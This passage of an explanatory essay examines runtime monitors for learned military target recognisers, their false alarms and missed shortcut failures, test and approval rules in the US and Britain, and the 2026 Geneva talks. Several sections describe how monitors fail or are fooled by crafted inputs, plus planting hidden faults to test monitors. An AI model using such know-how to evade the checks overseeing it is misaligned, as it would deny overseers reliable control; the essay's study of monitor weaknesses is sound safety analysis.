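The designers also have to decide when the learned system gets control back. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a weapon should lose permissions as soon as the evidence supporting them weakens, and regain them slowly. Otherwise a drone flying through patchy fog might lose and regain permissions every few seconds.

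### How many alarms are real

Suppose a recogniser makes 10,000 sightings, of which 1% are unfamiliar. Its monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 16% of the alarms are real, because familiar sightings are far more common than unfamiliar ones. An operator who checks five false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. The engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, so that only 1% of familiar sightings set off the alarm. That would cut the false alarms to 99, but the monitor would miss more of the unfamiliar sightings.

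The 95% catch rate is also generous. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on a strong image classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs. The best method for each test set still wrongly accepted 1.2% of unfamiliar plants, 21% of textures and 40% of pictures from a collection of other species. On the paper's new test set, the best method accepted 65%. At that rate, the monitor in the example would miss 65 of the 100 unfamiliar sightings and raise the same 495 false alarms.

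The new test set is hard because its 655 photographs look like the familiar classes. They come from ImageNet, where people had mislabeled them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". Every combination of network and method in the study accepted at least 51% of these pictures, except when the researchers gave the program the correct names of the unfamiliar objects to compare with each picture. The best network then accepted only 6%. An army could likewise give a monitor a list of tractors, buses and other vehicles that resemble its targets, but the list would include only what somebody had thought of.

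A buyer can't simply pick the method that wins a benchmark either. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five methods and found that the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a 3.1-million-image dataset for this research, warns that a method with a good average score can still make many errors at the strict thresholds that safety requires. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) concludes that a buyer may have to choose among the method with the best overall ranking, the one with the fewest false alarms and the one that reacts soonest.

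### When the wrong answer looks ordinary

A more basic weakness is that a monitor judges whether an input looks unusual, while a shortcut can fail on an input that looks quite ordinary. The two-cue model with weights (1, 3) shows how badly this can go. When a tank stands on the kind of ground that was always empty in the development data, the model's score is −8. It answers "no tank" with a confidence of

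$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 99.97\%.$$

When the background is blank, the score is 1 and the model correctly answers "tank" with 73% confidence. A monitor that flags answers below 95% confidence would therefore flag this correct answer but not the wrong one.

Measuring distance in the model's score doesn't help. The development pictures all have scores of 10 or −10. The tank on the wrong ground scores −8, only 2 away from the nearest of them, while the tank on a blank background is 9 away. A monitor that measured the two cues separately could do better, since no development picture combines a tank with that ground. But a real monitor usually has access only to pixels or the network's features.

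Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found the same weakness in an image network. They trained it to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which 70% of the birds had the matching background, then tested it on scenes of land and water without birds. A monitor based on the network's outputs accepted 74% of these empty scenes as familiar, but only 37% of unrelated pictures such as house numbers. A monitor based on feature distance accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, but 69% of the empty scenes. The network labelled about 94% of the water scenes "waterbird", so the classifier's reliance on the background also caused errors in the monitor. A military monitor could accept an empty muddy field as a tank in the same way.

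*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a method designed for shortcuts that nobody has identified, and reports that the method beats earlier ones. It also says that researchers have done little work on how shortcuts affect detection.

Li and colleagues think confidence and distance scores are the wrong tools for this task, because neither measures whether an input is of a kind the network wasn't trained on. A confidence score measures how strongly the network favours one label over the others, and a distance score measures how unusual the network's features for that input are. They trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance monitor was barely better than chance at separating the dogs from the familiar pictures, because the network's training had not required features that distinguish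 dogs from cats. By the same reasoning, a recogniser trained only to tell tanks from lorries may have no feature that separates a lorry from a bus.

The researchers also tested several popular remedies. Training a network to give low confidence to a collection of outside pictures made it better at spotting most new kinds of object, but reduced its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by over 10%. For a recogniser meant to work in snow, that loss could outweigh the gain. Another remedy is to add an "other" label. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger networks did better, but even the largest one tested had features that failed to separate some familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

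### What can be learned from familiar examples alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no method can reliably tell familiar data from unfamiliar data for every possible mix of the two. The training examples are all familiar, so they don't show where unfamiliar data begins. If the two kinds overlap, the same picture can belong to either, and no rule can always be right. Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. Fang and colleagues also gave conditions under which it can be learned, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They advised designing different methods for different situations.

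Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by disproving a conjecture in the earlier paper. They showed that detection remains impossible to learn in some cases, even with no limit set in advance on the number of training examples. But they also proved that detection is learnable when a gap of known width separates familiar data from unfamiliar data. The monitor then accepts an input only if it lies within the gap's width of a training example. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones.

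The two-cue model has such a gap. The tank on the wrong ground has cues of (1, −3), which is 2 away from the nearest development picture, so a monitor that reads both cues and allows a distance of 1 would flag it. For real pictures, nobody knows how wide the gap is or has a distance measure that guarantees there is one. The theorem gives engineers something to aim for, but they can't use it to certify a monitor for a weapon.

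### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag inputs that the system handles correctly, since a System A can handle snow it has never seen. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy added noise, and examined four of the copies closely. On simulated images without the noise, those four labelled 91% to 99% correctly, but the monitor flagged 48% to 92% of the same images.

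On real images from the MSTAR collection, taken at about the same angles as the simulated ones, the four networks mislabelled 8% to 24% of the pictures that the monitor did not flag as unfamiliar. The best network labelled 1,173 of 1,345 pictures correctly. Its monitor flagged 432 pictures, including 96 of the 172 errors. Excluding the flagged pictures lowered the error rate from 13% to about 8%, but also excluded 336 pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Rainey and colleagues concluded that their method was not a good proxy for whether a network can do its job.

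One answer is to train a monitor to predict errors directly. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) takes this approach, and cites several studies in which methods designed to spot unfamiliar inputs predicted errors poorly. But such a monitor needs examples of errors to learn from, and a System B makes few or none on its development data.

### Handing over in combat

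Handing control to a person works only if that person can take over. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists what an operator needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a radio link or physical control. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A drone with terminal guidance may have no radio link and only a few seconds left before impact. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues more generally that the conditions that make autonomy most useful are also those in which the models' fragility is most dangerous.

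An enemy can also manipulate the system's inputs. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) discuss the problem that inputs designed to cause mistakes pose for the idea of a human fail-safe. If the monitor classifies such an input as ordinary, the operator gets no alarm. An enemy could also stop the weapon by setting off the alarm on purpose, for example with smoke or odd paint. A strict threshold makes the alarm easier to set off.

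Stopping is not always safe. A surveillance drone can land and a loitering drone can often break off its attack, but a ship's defences against missiles can't wait while an operator studies an unfamiliar radar return. If the system doesn't fire, a missile may hit the ship, but if it does, it may shoot down an airliner. A monitor can detect that the situation is unfamiliar, but the designers still have to decide beforehand which error is worse.

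The National Academies describe monitors that take control when a system's output goes outside set limits, and recommend testing them by making the AI fail on purpose. For example, testers could plant a hidden fault in a model, trigger it, and check that the monitor reacts. This is a sensible minimum, but it only measures how the monitor responds to a failure the testers already know about.

### Compared with having no monitor

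Defenders of monitors can fairly reply that a monitor only has to be better than none. In the example of 10,000 sightings, suppose every unfamiliar sighting would have led to a wrong strike. The monitor prevents 95 wrong strikes and holds back 495 correct ones, so it is worth having if a wrong strike is more than about five times as bad as holding back a correct one. Most armies would accept that it is when the wrong target may be a bus. If the recogniser would have been right about half of the unfamiliar sightings anyway, a wrong strike would have to be more than about eleven times as bad.

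In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a small network for landing aircraft, which they trained to find runways in computer-generated pictures. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the operating envelope, another checked simple properties of the image, such as brightness, and the third checked the network's internal values. Without monitors, the network made errors on 20.2% of the pictures. With all three, errors got through on 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected correct results on another 31.1%.

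Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected about 41% of all the pictures to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitor of internal values did better by itself, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the pictures.

The image monitor had mixed results on damaged pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the pictures, and the monitor rejected every one. A monitor is clearly better than none there, and refusing to continue is the right response. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 39% of the pictures, but the monitor caught only about a sixth of the errors while rejecting a fifth of the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught slightly more errors. Dario and colleagues concluded that such monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical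 use.

A buyer should therefore compare a monitor both with no monitor and with random rejection at the same rate. The comparison with no monitor also assumes that commanders would use the weapon in the same places with or without the monitor. If they send an untested recogniser into snow only because it has a monitor, every snowy picture the monitor wrongly accepts is a new risk.

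## How armed forces approve learned systems, and what critics would require

Tests, inspection, proofs and monitors all miss some faults, so an armed force must decide how much evidence is enough before it gives a learned weapon to its troops. In the United States, the main rules for this decision are in the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further help from an operator, from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only what an operator has selected.

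### What the US directive requires

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before any unit uses them. For the second approval, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in use.

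Some of the rules concern conditions that the tests may have missed. Before units receive the weapon, somebody must already be monitoring for changes in the environment, the incoming data and how the weapon is used. If a later version differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, targets or intended environment, the officials must review it again. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, called this re-approval rule "a particularly consequential addition" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

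The rule is more useful when the approval describes the intended environment specifically. A winter deployment needs a new review if the approval covers only summer conditions in open country, but not if it covers "land operations in Europe".

The directive does not set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability itself, but makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how they are set. The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a network will behave in every condition.

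Many weapons are exempt from the senior review because they count as semi-autonomous. A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous if its operator picks the tank and the software only steers towards it. The same drone counts as autonomous if a commander sends it to find any tank of a particular model. This distinction is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for an attack, but it has little to do with whether the network has learned a shortcut. The network could be identical in both cases. If it has learned to track churned mud instead of tanks, it can drift off the chosen tank in the first case and pick the wrong object in the second.

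Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles are also exempt from the senior review. The directive's testing requirements still apply to all these weapons. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, which probably include staff software that only proposes targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

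In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). The update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, but there seem to be no public reports of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

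### Test data that the developers never see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has the more detailed rules on evidence. It covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, in which the intended users try out the whole system under realistic conditions. The manual distinguishes four sets of data.

| Dataset | Where the examples come from | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
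| Training | Real or synthetic data for the task | Yes |
| Validation | The same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Possibly the same population again | Yes |
| Independent test | Both familiar and unfamiliar conditions | No |

System A and System B can score the same on the first three sets. Testers may be able to tell them apart using the independent set, because it must include examples unlike the training data to show whether a system copes with changing conditions.

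Other requirements address problems that researchers have measured. Testers must allow for the same training data producing models that can differ from one training run to the next, as D'Amour and colleagues found with fifty copies of one network. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and checking whether the data lack combinations of features that occur in the field. Contracts should give testers access to the training data and trained weights. With the training images, testers could run a background-only control themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's percentages.

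The manual doesn't specify which unfamiliar conditions to include, or how many. It tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as those from defence planners. If no plan involves fighting in snow, the independent set may not include snow. The rule that the set must share no "common instance" with the other data would also allow near-duplicate images of the same parked tank. To catch the shortcut in the MSTAR images, testers would need a rule that also bars shared vehicles and locations.

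The manual addressed a criticism in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force. The study found that the Pentagon's operational test office had issued no formal guidance on testing AI and the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for it. According to the study, it is also "a certainty" that models in use will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

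A National Academies committee proposed that testing continue after a system enters service. The system would record what it sees, engineers would retrain it on the cases it got wrong, and testers would check the new version under both the old and the new conditions. For weapons, the committee wanted a short operational test before every substantial update. Some makers of self-driving cars already save the moments when the driver and the software disagree. But military units at the front may lack the bandwidth to send such recordings home, and a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its recordings. A test official told the committee that how much testing is enough was still an open question.

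The Pentagon has guidebooks instead of binding rules for tests during development. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* that September. The Pentagon office responsible for these tests has no formally approved policy yet, so it refers readers to its guidance.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Defense Department's test guidance is generally optional. The audit covers weapons of all kinds, not just learned ones. GAO found that the policies for most weapons spending largely failed to require early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continual feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly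 agreed with five. The recommendations are mainly meant to deliver weapons faster, and they don't specifically address conditions outside the test set. They could still help, because a tester who joins at the start can ask for pictures taken in winter while the developers are still collecting data.

### British rules and legal reviews

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its own rules for dependable AI, to put into practice five ethical principles it had adopted in 2022. One of these, reliability, requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A robust recogniser should presumably keep working when the weather changes, but the principle is too general to determine which changes testers should try.

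Britain must also review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined this treaty, but its Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a second legal review before units receive it.

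Lawyers generally assess a weapon by its normal or expected use. For a rifle, knowing the expected use gives them most of the information they need. For a learned recogniser, they also need to know how often it will mistake a bus for a tank, and they have to get that number from the testers. If the test report contains no results from snow, the lawyers have no basis for judging the recogniser's use in snow. They can exclude snow from the approved uses, but only if somebody tells them that the results are missing.

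### Faster approvals since 2025

The Pentagon now has fewer people to carry out these rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the operational test office to drop any functions that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. According to War on the Rocks, the order removed roughly half the staff and gave the office seven days to comply. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. GAO notes that in November 2025 Hegseth also ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

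Congress still requires the office to approve operational test plans for major defence programmes, a safeguard that covers the largest purchases better than small ones. A cheap drone, or new recognition software for an existing drone, is usually not a major programme, even if the army buys thousands of copies.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. Directive 3000.09 and the test manual are department policies, so the board could presumably waive parts of them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release.

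The 2024 manual doesn't cover the models with the shortest deadline, 30 days. It excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, until test procedures for it mature. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

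Thirty days can be enough time, since testers may need only a few well-chosen trials. But they need the data ready and enough people to run the trials. War on the Rocks argues that neither the operational test office nor the department's Responsible AI Office has the capacity, and that the department relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. Trump's June memorandum ordered standardised test methods but directed no money to them.

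Hegseth made the most direct change to the use of evidence in a memorandum on drone defences, signed on September 28, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers must use existing clearances and test results from other services and agencies to speed approval for commanders who face the same threat. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

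Much of this is sensible. If one service has checked that a jammer won't interfere with its own radios, another service gains little by checking the same equipment again. Learned recognisers are different because their reliability can depend on the place. Suppose testers in Arizona clear a recogniser that tells small drones from birds, and a base in Alaska then wants it. Somebody who believes that the software recognises the drones themselves would see no material change, but anyone who suspects that it relies on the clear desert sky behind them would want at least a few trials in Alaska.

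The memorandum also changes the incentives for approvers. They must sign an explanation if they reject a request. In a corrected version dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The reported rules do not require a similar explanation for an approval granted without tests in the new location.

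### Testing within a stated envelope

Many test engineers would say that an army only has to know how a system behaves where the army will use it, and that telling a safe system from a flawed one in every condition is unnecessarily hard. If testers have shown that a recogniser works on dry ground in summer, and commanders use it only there, a fault that appears only in snow does no harm. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI likewise call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses. Aircraft, vehicles and ammunition have operating limits too, and an aircraft that can't fly through a hurricane can still be safe within its limits.

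This position is well supported, because when trials match the conditions of use, a clean record limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) argues that rigorous methods for checking military AI are more important than ever as the technology spreads. Better methods would make approval for a defined set of conditions more trustworthy.

People write the envelope in terms that matter to them, such as season, range and vehicle type, but the network may depend on something that nobody listed. Suppose the envelope is "summer, daylight, open ground", and every tank in the tests stood on churned mud. A tank on an asphalt road is still inside the envelope, but a network that relies on mud may miss it, even though the commander has followed the rules.

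Range tests seldom sample operating conditions at random, and staff tend to put the tanks wherever parking is possible. Random sampling across the full range of conditions would eventually include some tanks on roads.

Somebody also has to notice when the system leaves its envelope. A clock can show that summer has ended, and a satellite receiver can show that a drone has crossed a boundary. No instrument shows that the ground has become unfamiliar in a way that affects the network's performance, and monitors that try to detect this miss many cases. The position is therefore strongest when the weapon can reliably measure the conditions that define its envelope, and when tests cover that envelope densely. A radar that defends one ship against one class of missile comes much closer to meeting both requirements than a drone that hunts vehicles along a whole front.

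### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people, since a base without working defences against drones may lose soldiers every week while officials debate test plans. In the Department of Defense's July 2025 memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which the military equipment site Soldier Systems reprinted, Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance." The memorandum also commits the department to investing in one-way attack drones. Speed is also a concern in the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes as warning that the pace of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

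A supporter of early use can also point out that soldiers make mistakes too, and may be tired, frightened or badly trained. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, waiting until it is nearly perfect means more people die. Engineers also learn things from use that they would never learn on a test range.

Simple arithmetic can show when this argument works. Let $b$ be the number of lives that the system would save each month, and $d$ the number of months of delay. Let $p$ be the probability that it is a System B, $h$ the number of deaths that its fault would cause, and $r$ the chance that tests during the delay would reveal the fault in time to prevent them. Waiting costs $bd$ lives and saves $prh$ on average, so it is better to field the system now if

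$$b\,d > p\,r\,h .$$

Suppose the system would save four lives a month, there is a 10% chance that it is a B, and its fault would kill 200 people, perhaps by shooting down an airliner. Delaying it three months for more tests would lose 12 lives. If the tests include the condition that triggers the fault and have a 90% chance of revealing it, they save 18 lives on average, which justifies the delay. If they only repeat familiar conditions, $r$ is zero and the delay loses 12 lives without saving any.

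Supporters of speed are therefore right to object to long test programmes that repeat what testers already know. But the same calculation strongly supports short tests in new conditions. If a week of testing in snow had the same 90% chance of finding the fault, about one life would be lost to the delay and 18 would be saved. Officials who waive all testing to save time lose these useful tests as well as the wasteful ones. GAO adds that people often blame testing for delays that began with unrealistic plans, because the problems first become visible during tests.

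Comparing average error rates is also less reassuring than it seems, because averages don't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose 100 sentries each wrongly identify 2% of approaching vehicles, and 100 copies of a recogniser wrongly identify 1%. The copies make half as many mistakes over a year, but those mistakes may all happen in the few days when it snows, at every post at once. Commanders can plan more easily for scattered mistakes than for simultaneous ones. A fair comparison would test people and machines in the same unusual conditions. In the best-known public figures for Maven, which date from 2024, human analysts did better than the system, but the conditions are not specified.

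Learning from use has limits too, because somebody has to see the mistakes and report them. Such reporting is realistic for a counter-drone system at a home base with good communications, so early use under close supervision may be reasonable there. It is much less realistic for an attack drone that loses its radio link over enemy territory.

### Limiting the damage

Another approach is to limit the damage a system could do, whether it is an A or a B. In a 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre argued that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, so a military should also look at how much damage an autonomous weapon could do before a person stops it. A weapon that fires once and waits for an operator could do far less damage than one that can keep attacking for hours. Commanders can limit the time, the area, the number of shots and the kind of target without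 knowing which fault they are guarding against.

The US directive already contains part of this idea. Autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023, and concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum, so the protection depends on the bounds the commander chooses, which could be as wide as a week and a whole province.

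Ordinary software can enforce limits on operating area, time and number of shots without relying on the network. A limit on the kind of target is weaker because it depends on the network to identify the target. If the rule is "attack only tanks", a learned shortcut that makes the network mistake something else for a tank can also cause the system to break the rule.

The harm a shared fault can do also depends on how many copies of the system are in use. Suppose 40 launchers can each make ten attacks before an operator checks the results. If a shared fault makes every attack in snow go wrong, the force could hit 400 wrong targets before anybody notices. Reducing the limit to two attacks per launcher brings that down to 80, and letting only five launchers operate on the first snowy day brings it down to ten. Rules that cover only a single weapon don't limit this total. A commander who introduces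 the system gradually in each new condition avoids most of the possible harm and also collects evidence from that condition.

Military planners will answer that tight limits remove much of the reason for autonomy. A drone that must ask permission after each attack can't attack again while the enemy is jamming its radio, and a ship facing 30 missiles can't stop after the second shot. Even under tight limits, a single wrong strike can kill many people if it hits a crowded bus. The limits reduce the harm from an undetected fault, but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

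Limiting the harm a fault can cause depends less than the other approaches on telling a safe system from one that will fail in an untested situation, which is a strong reason to do it with any learned weapon. If a fault could cause ten wrong strikes at most, a commander can accept weaker test evidence than if it could cause 400.

### Prohibiting weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts other autonomous weapons, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021, its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has covered those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots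 also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those that humans can't meaningfully control.

The legal argument starts from armed forces' existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. If that person also can't foresee how the recogniser will behave in the conditions it meets, it is hard to see how they could judge the likely harm to civilians. On this view, ignorance about a System B is a reason not to use it, and the burden of proof falls on the state that wants the weapon.

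The evidence on learned systems supports much of the critics' argument. Passing every test provides no evidence about conditions the tests left out, and no current method of inspection or proof can reliably show how a system will behave in them. If the law requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects across an open battlefield, many learned weapons would not meet that requirement today.

The word "sufficiently" is hard to define. Artillery shells scatter and missiles malfunction, but most are legal because armies can estimate how often and how far they miss. A ban needs a comparable standard for learned systems, and the inspectors who apply it would face the same problem as the buyers. If the standard were low, every state could claim that its weapons pass. Requiring proof of good behaviour in all conditions would rule out almost every learned recogniser, including those that might have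 hit fewer civilians than the weapons they replaced.

The Red Cross has a partial answer, because it combines the ban with human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. A weapon whose effects nobody can predict across a country may be predictable enough over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. These limits bring the Red Cross's position fairly close to Scharre's argument about damage, though the Red Cross would make the limits law and ban some weapons entirely.

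A treaty would be difficult to enforce, since a drone that leaves the final decision to its operator can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Even a weakened treaty could specify which tests states must run and which records they must keep, and courts and investigators could ask for the results and records after a disputed strike.

### The Geneva talks

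States discussed these proposals in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations had asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements that a future instrument could contain, but had not decided whether it should be binding.

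Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

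Early on November 21, the conference settled on a weaker mandate. The experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

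According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), the agreement to extend the talks creates no new restrictions and commits nobody to binding rules. Existing humanitarian law still applies. Until at least 2028, each state will probably decide for itself whether to test a recogniser in snow before using it there, and whether to disclose the result.
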